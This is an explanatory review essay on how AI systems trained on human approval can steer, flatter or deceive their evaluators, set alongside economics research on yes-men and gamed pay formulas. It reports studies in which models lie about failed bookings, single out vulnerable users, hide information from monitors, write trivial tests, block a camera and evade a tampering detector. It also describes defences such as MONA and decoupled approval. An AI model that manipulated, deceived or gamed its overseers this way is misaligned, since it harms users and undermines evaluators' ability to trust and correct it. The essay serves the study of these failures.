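These experiments were short, and participants played for very small sums and had no reason to suspect an attempt to influence them. In the first task, the adversary controlled every reward, whereas an evaluator usually has other sources of information. The results show that people learn in regular enough ways to be exploited, but they don't show how large the effect would be on an experienced evaluator who was alert to manipulation.

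*Attractor Inversion*, a reanalysis by George, Iyer and colleagues, suggests that some people are much harder to steer than others. The researchers fitted very small neural networks to choices in the first two tasks to see how a person's preference moved after each outcome. They found that the adversary changed the overall pattern, not just single choices. For example, when choices went unrewarded, preference settled at a clearly positive level instead of a slightly negative one. People's patterns beforehand predicted their susceptibility (a correlation of −0.60), and 36% of people resisted. The researchers propose looking for the same change in users' behaviour logs as a sign that a system is steering them. The correlation would also help anyone pick out the easiest targets.

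In *Learning to Lie* (2025), Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues tested a situation closer to evaluating an AI system. Teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. They discussed each question, then divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. The team's score was the number of points it had given to those who were right. For the first ten questions, the assistant was honest and 75% accurate. For the last 15, it used a model of the team's trust to decide when to lie. When it lied, it backed the wrong answer of whichever student had been most accurate so far.

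The attack caused a statistically significant drop in scores in the 13 teams where the assistant's model of trust was a neural network fitted to data from earlier play. In the other 12 teams, the assistant used a simpler model from psychology, and the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). This again suggests that steering depends on predicting people well. The teams learned to distrust the assistant only after it had lowered their scores, even though they saw the correct answer after every question. Four language models that divided the points in the students' place were also vulnerable, so having software do the evaluation would not have solved the problem.

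### Learning rules that resist steering

A learner with no swap regret would have escaped the trap in the three-choice game. Hartline explains that such a learner keeps a separate record for each of her own choices. When she moves from Left to Right, she starts a new record for the rounds in which she plays Right. After one round of Bottom, that record shows that Mid would have earned 1 point, Right 0 and Left −1. She moves to Mid almost immediately, because the 500 rounds in which Mid would have done very badly are in the record for Left.

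No other kind of no-regret learner has this protection in every game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner who can have high swap regret, there is a game in which an optimiser earns substantially more than its Stackelberg value, although the optimiser may need many choices. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) likewise finds that a no-regret learner resists manipulation only if it also has no swap regret.

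The protection can take a long time to work when the learner loses little from her mistakes. Hartline gives an example in which the optimiser's Stackelberg value is zero, but the optimiser earns a full point whenever the learner makes a choice that lowers her payoff by a tiny amount, say 0.01. A learner whose average regret has fallen to 0.01 could still be making that mistake in every round. Chatbot ratings have this structure, because a careless thumbs-up has almost no effect on the user but may matter a great deal in training. Hartline also notes that learners need stronger rules than no swap regret when the players have private information or the game has several stages. An AI system often knows things about its work that its evaluator doesn't, so this limitation probably applies to most real evaluations.

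A person probably couldn't follow such a rule unaided. Someone who rates answers from 1 to 5 would have to compare each rating with the four others, which means keeping 20 running comparisons. She would also have to estimate what would have happened if she had given a different rating, and she usually has no way to find out.

An easier defense is to forget old evidence. In the three-choice game, a learner who counted only the last 20 rounds would move from Right to Mid eight or nine rounds after the switch to Bottom, rather than 450. But a short memory lets a system regain trust quickly. The more damaging attack in Musaffar and colleagues' experiment used a model of trust based on only the last five rounds.

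*Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that an optimiser facing two or more learners can't always secure even its Stackelberg value. In the simplest example, two learners each earn a point when their choices match. Once they match on one choice, neither has any regret, so they can repeat it forever, even though it earns the optimiser nothing and matching on the other choice would earn it a point. Raters whose pay depends on agreeing with each other might settle into a similar convention, which could make them hard to steer but would not make their ratings more accurate.

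An organisation could come closer to the ideal rule than one person can. It could record whether a reviewer accepted each piece of work unchecked, skimmed it or checked it thoroughly, and re-examine a random share of each group. The re-examinations would show what a different level of checking would have achieved, and separate records would prevent good results from one level of checking being used to justify another. The share would have to stay the same however good the results looked, because a system that was building up trust would produce excellent results until it had a reason to stop.

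## How a system can change what its evaluators value

Rechecking a reviewer's work is reliable only if the people who recheck it still want what they wanted at the start. A system can change what people want, so it can raise its score by making them easier to please.

### Three kinds of learning process

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its goal from people while already acting on that goal. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier, so the child would score 10 with the banking goal and 1 with the medical goal. The child wants to score as high as possible on whichever goal it adopts. The child stands for the AI system, the parents for its evaluators and the adopted goal for the metric.

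A learning process is a rule that gives the probability of each goal after any course of events. There are three kinds:

- In a riggable process, the system's choices change the goal it can expect to learn. Formally, the average of the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities, depends on how the system behaves.
- In an unriggable but influenceable process, the system's choices leave that average alone but can still change which goal it learns in a particular case.
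- In an uninfluenceable process, facts that the system can't affect settle the goal, and its actions only reveal those facts.

The same rule, "adopt whatever the parent says", can be any of the three, depending on what the parents are like.

| The parents | Expected score if the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will say banker, he will say doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |
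| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |

The last two rows have the same numbers, but the choice of parent matters only in the middle row. There the parents disagree half the time, and when they do, the child's goal depends on which parent it asked. The child can change the standard by choosing whom to ask, without changing either parent's mind. A system that could also persuade the father to change his mind would have a second way to change the standard.

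A riggable process can lead a system to choose an action when another would have scored better on every goal it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother loses the child a point, whatever the child's goal. In the top row the child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1, even though asking the father would have left the child a point better off as either a banker or a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to this kind of waste. They also prove that any riggable process would lead to it for some set of goals, with the structure of the learning unchanged.

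A system can still exploit an unriggable process. For example, a coin toss might decide whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can press a switch that swaps the two goals, a win for white and a win for black, but not the sides. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But a program that presses the switch will be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

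A fixed metric is trivially uninfluenceable. If the child's goal is "become a doctor" whatever anyone says, choosing which parent to ask can't change it. But the child also learns nothing from asking. If the parents agree and either answer is equally likely, the goal is wrong half the time. An uninfluenceable metric can also still be gamed. The video site's ranking system could drive diversity to its minimum without changing the metric.

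Whether a process can learn from people and still be uninfluenceable remains an open question. Armstrong and colleagues think that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, meaning that the system could gain from influencing it. This appears to apply to refreshing a reward model, because the system's behaviour affects what people will say at the next refresh. Whether the system learns to exert that influence depends on whether training gives it credit for scores that come after it has changed what people value.

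### Asking what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues offer a general method for making a learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with an envelope. Consider three instructions to a new system:

1. Maximise the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
2. Maximise the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour.
3. Maximise the reward that would have been in this envelope in an hour if we had not switched you on.

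The first is safe from influence but can't reflect anything people learn later. The second gives the system an incentive to write its own reward. Under the third, the system can still write in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

To apply this to any learning process, a designer picks a default behavior for the system. The goal is then the one the process would have produced if the system had behaved that way. Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world where a robot can ask either parent and then collect money or a stethoscope. The robot loses 0.1 points per step. The default was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

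| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent did | Its score by its own goal | Its score by the correct goal | Score of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Went to ask the mother, though it knew her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Avoided both parents and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asked the father, who was closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

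The middle row is the most worrying for human evaluation. The ordinary agent knew that either parent would say "doctor". As long as it asked neither, its goal stayed an even mixture of the two, and the money counted for half its value. An assistant with the same incentive would avoid showing its work to anyone likely to object.

Most designers could not meet the method's requirements. Someone has to choose the default, and this choice can decide whose view counts. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been the correct one. The system also has to estimate what would have happened in circumstances that never occurred. In the formal model it knows all the relevant probabilities, but a real assistant would have to work out what a user would think of an answer if she had not spent the past year talking to it. Finally, the designer must define terms such as "asking"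 and "parent" precisely in advance.

Even if all this works, the method has the further drawback of excluding education along with manipulation. If an assistant explains a security flaw to a programmer and she comes to care about it, her new concern doesn't count, because she would not have had it without the assistant.

### Which version of a person counts

Carroll and colleagues model a person whose values can change. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions that consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function that scores each step. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person scores a step. The system's actions can change this state, so the person may later score the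 same step differently.

In one example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob now scores this at −100 and wants the system never to do it, even if he later becomes a believer. If he did become one, he would score it at +100 and want the system always to do it, even if he later stopped believing. No behavior is best by both sets of scores, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous. Adding Bob's state of mind to the description of the world would help the system predict him, but it would not settle which set of scores the system should add up.

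Most people will side with the original Bob, but the mathematics doesn't justify that choice, because the same numbers can describe a case where the influence seems welcome. If the example were about piano practice instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob hated practising until he could play, many people would side with the later Bob. Choosing between the original and later Bob requires a value judgement from outside the model.

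Serving a person's earlier preferences isn't always right either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step scores −10 points by the standard he has as a poet.

The table sets out their eight candidate definitions of what the system should maximise.

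| Whose scores count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment, as he then is | Changing him pays if his later scores make up for the cost |
| The person at the end | His earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even in a single step |
| The person at the start | The system may stop him from changing his mind, or push Derek into poetry |
| The person he would have become without the system | The system can't help him improve on that course, and may still push Derek |
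| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the natural course of his values unchanged | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays off immediately, and the system is less capable |
| One version that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still push him away from that version |
| Every version he could become, none of whom may do worse than if the system did nothing | One dissenting version can block everything, as happens with Bob |

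Some of these are close to current practice. A recommender system that maximises engagement over time resembles the first row. RLHF for language models partly resembles the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Refreshing doesn't necessarily help, because if Bob has become a believer, he will tell the developers that he wants more of the same.

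The optimisation horizon, or how many steps ahead training takes into account, also affects whether a system gains by influencing someone. Converting Bob loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so if leaving him alone scores zero, converting him scores higher once the horizon reaches three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for the first definition in the table, in cases where the person has two possible versions and can't change back. If the system can earn a higher long-run average score from the second version than from the first, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile.

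Shortening the horizon removes that incentive but can encourage clickbait, which raises clicks today and reduces trust later. A system is penalized for the lost trust only if its horizon is long enough to include it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

These are toy examples in which the modeller already knows every version of the person. They show that each definition can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues point out that people help friends whose wishes change even though they have no settled theory of how to do it, so AI systems might also manage acceptable compromises.

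### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training finds such influence in practice. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to its latest conversations. The users were simulated by other language models, and no real people took part. There were four settings:

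- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were undecided about a harmful act and gave better ratings later if they did it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
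- In political conversations, users approved of agreement, and the model learned to endorse even extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user could be won over by harmful means. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users give feedback that discouraged harmful answers. Even when only 2% of users remained vulnerable, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening at 2%, and it occurred even when the descriptions didn't say outright that a user was gullible.

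A majority of careful evaluators offers less protection than it might seem to when a system can tell users apart. If everyone receives the same flattering answer, the low ratings from the 98% who dislike it outweigh the high ratings from the 2% who like it. If the system instead gives each group the answer it prefers, the 98% never see the flattering answer and can't rate it down.

The safeguards did not work well. Mixing standard safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks and so made the model look safer than it was. Even without the added safety data, those benchmarks were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. Training often had little effect on sycophancy and toxicity scores, and it had no effect on them when 2% of users were vulnerable.

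The other safeguard used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. None of the versions Williams and colleagues tried was clearly best. Filtering often reduced the harm, but in the therapy and political settings the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the destination. Users might eventually discover a false booking, but they probably would not notice that the assistant had discouraged them from taking a trip.

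How much of this is shaping is debatable. The therapy users already wanted encouragement and the political users already wanted agreement, so the model exploited existing preferences. The booking results show deception. The advice setting comes closest to shaping, because the chatbot changes what the user does, and the user then gives ratings after having done it and enjoyed it. But Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, and every conversation lasted only one or two turns. When they tried training over as many as ten turns, the training was unstable and the harm did not increase much. The experiments are good evidence that models learn to influence users when this raises their ratings, but much weaker evidence that training produces lasting changes in people's values.

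### What real users' reactions have shown

Since then, developers have trained models on real users' reactions and reported some of the results. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict the heart emojis that people leave on messages from Meta's AI chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. They combined this model with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each.

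| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version therefore began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

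The goodbyes are ordinary gaming of a reward model and were easy to see. The other changes are harder to interpret. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues had earlier found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Like rising ratings, this correlation could reflect either good service or growing attachment.

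The GPT-4o update also used real users' votes. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened generally. This may be relevant to targeting, because memory gives a deployed system the kind of background information that the simulated therapist used to pick out vulnerable users.

None of this shows that a deployed system changed what its users value, because neither company reported measuring that. Such a change would also be hard to detect from complaints. Cursor describes each attempted exploit of its live training as, in effect, a bug report, and argues that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. But a user whose standards have changed has nothing to complain about, and the reward may accurately capture what she now wants.

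### Removing the payoff from influence

The main reply to these problems is to stop rewarding a system for what its influence brings in later, so that nobody has to detect the influence. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each step by its immediate reward plus all the expected rewards that follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace the later rewards with a forecast:

score for a step = immediate reward + approval

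Approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be, made without seeing the outcome. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, because the training is short-sighted and the overseer supplies the foresight. Under this rule, the system earns no credit for the 100 points Bob will award after it converts him. Short-sighted training alone would encourage clickbait, but an overseer who foresees users' disappointment can mark it down.

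Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods.

- A coding model wrote its own tests and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. MONA gave it a lower measured score but better results on hidden tests.
- A model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without using nationality.
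- In a grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw the box go in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in two boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one.

The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what a frozen copy of the loan model decided after reading each rewritten application, the hidden signals came back. This requirement conflicts with a promising defence against flattery, which is to let people see how advice turned out before they rate it. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a version that shows raters simulated outcomes, but they prefer forecasts because rating by outcomes can reward a system for plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

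The most obvious drawback of MONA is weaker performance, because a system can't learn a brilliant plan that its overseer fails to appreciate. The standard example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and repair most exploits.

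MONA also does not prevent exploits that work in a single step, including sycophancy. The therapy and political conversations in the simulated-user experiments consisted of one reply each, so MONA would have made no difference in them if the users' own votes had served as the approval. A system trained with MONA still gains by swaying whoever approves the current step, and loses only the incentive to influence people in preparation for later steps.

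In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) address this remaining incentive. One of their motivating cases is a personal assistant that learns to make its user more generous with ratings. Their method draws two actions independently from the system's current behaviour. The system carries out one, asks the user about the other, and trains only on her answer.

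Suppose a useful reply deserves 5 points and a flattering one deserves 2, but flattery puts the user in such a good mood that she adds 10 points to whatever she rates next. In ordinary training, the useful reply scores 5 and the flattering one scores 12, so training favours flattery. If the system instead uses decoupled approval and flatters half the time, the good mood adds an average of 5 points to either kind of reply. The useful reply then averages 10 and the flattering one 7, so training favours the useful reply.

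Uesato and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a simulated 3D world. They stored the agents' feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agents could move, and they counted the episodes in which an agent corrupted its feedback.

| Training method | Episodes with corrupted feedback |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% |
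| Short-sighted training on approval | 18% or 26%, depending on the algorithm |
| Decoupled approval | 6% or 12% |

An agent that learned from rewards it couldn't reach still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident. The better decoupled version therefore had no visible tendency to tamper. The agent with the detector had learned to evade it.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that influence adds the same amount to the score of every action the system might ask about. A good mood may raise all scores about equally, but a change of taste does not. If flattery makes the user fonder of flattery in particular, the 10 points go only to flattering replies. If the system flatters half the time, training then compares 5 for the useful reply with 7 for the flattering one, and flattery wins. Usefulness wins here only if the system flatters less than 30% of the time.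 Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that the method can still work in such cases if the system rarely takes the corrupting action. A lasting change of taste would be harder to handle, because it would keep adding points after the flattery had stopped. Bob's conversion is of this kind, since it raises his score only for conspiracy theories.

Decoupling also makes the evaluator's job harder. She has to judge replies that the system never gave, which means imagining where they would have led. The agents in the experiment trained for roughly 100 million steps, with approval from a network that had learned the true rewards. No group of people could supply that many judgements, or judgements that good. Both methods depend on an evaluator correctly predicting whether a step will turn out well. If she is wrong, training will reinforce her mistake, and nothing in the training will correct it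 because the outcome doesn't affect the reward.

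## Managers' judgement compared with performance formulas

Employers had to choose between formulas and human judgement long before AI developers did, and many use both for the same employees. A commission plan is a fixed metric while it is in force. A manager who decides bonuses at the end of the year is an adaptive evaluator, and employees can spend the year trying to impress her.

### What formulas do to work

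*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes several pay formulas that backfired. Division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying early for services. Sears based its car mechanics' pay on the profits from repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics talked customers into repairs they didn't need. California officials prepared to close the company's repair shops across the state, and Sears abolished the pay plan in 1992.

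The standard explanation comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). In their model, an employee divides her attention among several tasks, and the burden on her depends only on the total. Paying her more for one task therefore draws her attention away from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive for the measurable one should be. A fixed wage is sometimes the best contract, even when one task can be measured well.

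Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary is willing to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how she spends them. If the school asks for 25 hours on basic skills and 15 on writing and curiosity, she will do that. Once the school adds a small bonus for test scores, every hour she spends on writing reduces the bonus she could earn, so she spends all 40 hours on the test. Most teachers care about more than this one does, but the bonus still gives them a reason to spend more time on the test. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her students the test answers to improve her own rating.

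The result resembles the theorems about incomplete metrics, but an employer has remedies that those theorems leave out. Besides paying a fixed wage, she can put the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weak ones. She can also restrict competing activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this last remedy to explain why a salesperson on commission should have more freedom to do personal business at work than a bureaucrat on a salary, since the commission already directs the salesperson's attention to the job.

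Commissions can still go wrong when the formula depends on dates. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading seller of enterprise software, the large systems that companies use to run their operations, which can take years to sell. Kwak, who worked for two companies in the industry, writes in *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014) that hardly anything matters more to a salesperson than the commission plan. The company Larkin studied paid an accelerating commission, with a rate that rose as a salesperson sold more.

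Suppose a salesperson earns a 2% commission on her first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 10% on everything above that. If she has already sold $1 million, she would earn $100,000 by closing another $1 million deal now, but only $20,000 if it were her only deal next quarter. She can offer the customer 20% off to sign early and still earn $80,000, while the company gives up $200,000 in revenue.

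Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal benefited them, which cost the company 6–8% of its revenue. This figure includes only the loss from gaming. The same commissions may have led people to sell more, so the company wouldn't necessarily have earned more without them.

Giving a manager control over a performance formula doesn't prevent gaming if she is judged by a formula herself. In *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, Benson (2013) studied sales managers who were close to meeting their own quotas and so had a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and lower the salespeople's quotas. Using records from 244 firms, Benson estimates that this motive explains 13–15% of the quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers.

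### Why judgement produces yes-men

When no formula captures the work, a manager has to rely on her own opinion of it. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that this gives employees a reason to tell her what she already thinks. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model:

1. A manager needs to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a machine.
2. An employee can investigate, and the harder he works, the more accurate his finding.
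3. The manager has a rougher estimate of her own. Nobody will ever learn the true number.
4. She can't see how hard he worked, so she pays him more the closer his report comes to her estimate.
5. He can also find out something about her estimate.

Without step 5, the scheme works. Suppose the manager's estimate has an average squared error of 16, while the employee's has an average squared error of 4 if he works hard and 25 if he doesn't. If their mistakes are independent, the average squared gap between the two estimates is 20 when he works hard and 41 when he doesn't. Rewarding a small gap therefore rewards effort, even though her estimate is worse than his when he works hard.

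Now suppose he picks up a hint about her estimate, and the hint has an average squared error of 5. His finding is 120, and the hint puts her estimate at 100. If he had no other information about the true number, his best guess would give his own finding a weight of 84%, for a total of about 117. But he is paid for predicting her estimate, and the best prediction gives his finding a weight of only 20%, so he reports 104.

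The manager can't easily undo this, even if she knows exactly what he is doing. To recover his finding, she has to subtract the part of the report that reflects her own view and multiply what remains by five. Multiplying also magnifies the error in his hint, so the recovered finding has an average squared error of 84, which is worse than that of her original estimate.

The problem in this model arises because the manager uses her own opinion as the standard. She isn't vain and doesn't enjoy agreement, so learning to see through flattery wouldn't help her. People who rate an AI system's answers are in a similar position whenever they can't check the facts. This may partly explain why agreement with a user's views predicted people's choices so well in the study by Sharma and colleagues.

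Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its employees honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute this trade-off, showing that an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. If they are right, yes-men result from badly designed contracts rather than from subjective judgement itself. But real contracts may well be badly designed. Prendergast (1999), surveying the research in *The Provision of Incentives in Firms*, found considerable evidence that people respond to performance pay, but less evidence that firms write the contracts that theory recommends.

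Competition between employees may not help either. In *Yes Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins model employees who gather information for an investment decision and are ranked against each other. The contest itself can push them to agree too much with preconceived notions, and the paired comparisons used in RLHF are also contests.

Overcoming Bias raises a different objection to Prendergast's model, in which the manager should hide her opinion until the last moment and keep employees from comparing notes. Real managers who have yes-men tend to make their opinions obvious. One suggested reason is that their own bosses judge them by how well they and their subordinates agree. This suggests that some organisations produce conformity for reasons the model leaves out, though it doesn't refute the model. The advice to hide one's opinion still seems sound, and some of the ChatGPT users on Reddit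 already followed it.

### Hiding the evaluator

An employee can also try to influence the manager directly. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed the theory of such "influence activities" in 1988, and de Janvry, He and colleagues tested it in a large field experiment, reported in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (2023). In the theory, productive influence is real work that an employee chooses because the evaluator will see it, while nonproductive influence includes flattery, making the boss's tea and collecting their children from school. Even productive influence can harm an organisation if it displaces more useful work.

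The experiment covered 3,785 college graduates on two-year government contracts, who worked as clerks, teachers and nurses in rural townships in two Chinese provinces. Each had two supervisors, a party leader and an administrative leader, but only one supervisor's rating counted towards a permanent post, which most of the graduates badly wanted. The researchers chose that supervisor at random. At the start, in September 2017, they told two-thirds of the graduates which supervisor it was. They told the rest that a draw at the end of the evaluation period would decide. Supervisors were not officially told who had been chosen.

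A simple version of the researchers' model shows why keeping the evaluator's identity secret should matter. Suppose an hour of work that both supervisors value raises the rating each would give a graduate by 0.8 points, while an hour spent pleasing one supervisor raises that supervisor's rating by 1 point and leaves the other's unchanged. A graduate who knows which supervisor will be the evaluator gets a higher rating by pleasing that supervisor. If each supervisor has a 50% chance of being the evaluator, an hour spent pleasing one of them raises the graduate's rating by only 0.5 points on average, so work that both value is the better choice.

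When graduates knew which supervisor would evaluate them, that supervisor rated them 0.31 points higher on a 1-to-7 scale than the other supervisor did. The two supervisors' ratings did not differ significantly when graduates didn't know. In June 2018 the researchers also collected anonymous ratings from colleagues, whose opinions had no effect on promotion.

| Measure | Effect of hiding the evaluator |
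|---|---|
| Rating by the evaluating supervisor | +0.05 points (not statistically significant) |
| Rating by the other supervisor | +0.22 points |
| Average rating by colleagues | +0.22 points |
| Monthly pay | +49 yuan, or 2.3% |
| Monthly pay of nurses | +116 yuan, or 6.2% |

The improvement in colleagues' ratings was about as large as the gap in ratings between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Basic salaries were fixed, so any difference in pay came from bonuses, which depended partly on countable things such as night shifts. The increase in the nurses' pay was equivalent to nearly six extra night shifts a month. But that comparison included only 193 nurses, and the result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

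The first row of the table matters most to anyone who trains a system on approval. The rating that decided promotion barely changed, even though colleagues, the other supervisor and the pay records all indicated better work. Graduates who knew their evaluator earned about the same score as those who didn't, while doing less of the work that everyone else valued. An organisation that looked only at the official rating would have concluded that the two schemes were equally good.

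Much of the graduates' effort to influence their evaluator was productive. Those who knew who the evaluator was reported doing slightly more of the tasks he assigned, and they improved more in the areas he considered important. The evidence of flattery is indirect. Hiding the evaluator's identity reduced the share of graduates who named relations with their supervisors as the hardest part of the job by three percentage points. De Janvry and colleagues take no firm position on how common flattery was.

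Evaluators also rated graduates from their own home county 0.19 points higher, but only when the graduates knew who was evaluating them. If evaluators had just preferred people from home, the bias should have appeared whether or not the graduates knew. It seems that shared origins made an evaluator easier to influence. An audit that gave evaluators finished work to grade might therefore find no bias, because nobody would be trying to exploit it.

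About a quarter of the graduates left the study's sample, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs, although hiding the evaluator didn't affect how many left. Colleagues also rated generously: on average, 71% of them placed the graduate in the top 10% of the organisation. Random assignment protects the comparison between the schemes from both problems, but the ratings are a poor measure of how good the work was in absolute terms.

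The experiment also wasn't designed to detect shaping. Supervisors gave higher ratings to people who catered to them, but we don't know whether nine months of this changed what the supervisors counted as good work.

### Why firms use both

Formulas can distort work and managers can be influenced, so a firm might combine the two in the hope that each will make up for the other's faults. At Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, about half of workers' pay came from a piece rate for each item they produced, and the other half from a yearly bonus based on a supervisor's view of their dependability, cooperation and ideas. According to Baker and colleagues, both pay and productivity were about twice the manufacturing average or more.

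Baker and colleagues explain such mixtures with a model in which a worker's true contribution is too complex to prove in court. A formula has to use a measurable proxy instead. On some days effort raises the proxy more than the contribution, and on other days less. Let μ be the ratio of the two effects, with an average of 1. If the company uses only a formula, the best bonus for success on the proxy, as a share of what a real success is worth to the company, is

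1 / (1 + variance of μ)

If μ is always 1, the company should pay the full value. If μ is 0 on half of the days and 2 on the other half, its variance is 1, and the company should pay only half. The worker knows μ each day, so a larger bonus would mainly increase effort on days when the proxy is easy to raise.

A supervisor can see a worker's true contribution, so a bonus based on her judgement avoids the distortion caused by a performance formula. But because no court can check her judgement, the company can call the work poor and keep the money. Workers will expect the bonus to be paid only if the company would lose more by destroying their trust than it would save by not paying.

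If the formula works well by itself, the company can break its promise of a discretionary bonus and fall back on the formula, so workers have less reason to trust the promise. If the formula is too weak to support the business alone, improving it can make the promise more credible, because the company then has a more valuable relationship with its workers to protect. In some cases the formula and the bonus work together although neither would work alone. Baker and colleagues think that Lincoln Electric's piece rate helped to sustain its large bonuses in this way.

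Supervisors can also use judgement to correct the formula. If a supervisor can see afterwards that a worker had an easy day, she can give less credit for the same output. At Lincoln Electric, the quantity a worker produced counted towards both piece-rate pay and the discretionary bonus, which gave supervisors room to make such corrections. OpenAI's decision to let qualitative concerns block a release despite good metrics follows a similar logic.

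Baker and colleagues find that the less accurate a supervisor's judgement is, the less the company should rely on it and the more it should rely on the formula. They leave supervisors' bias mostly to later work, so their case for combining judgement with a formula doesn't fully account for yes-men or influence activities.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An employee who tries to influence an evaluator has less time for other work. A graduate who is making tea for the party leader isn't visiting villagers, and much of the harm in the Chinese experiment came from such choices. A chatbot can add a compliment to an answer with almost no extra computation. Its flattery might therefore take less away from good work, but there is also less to discourage it.

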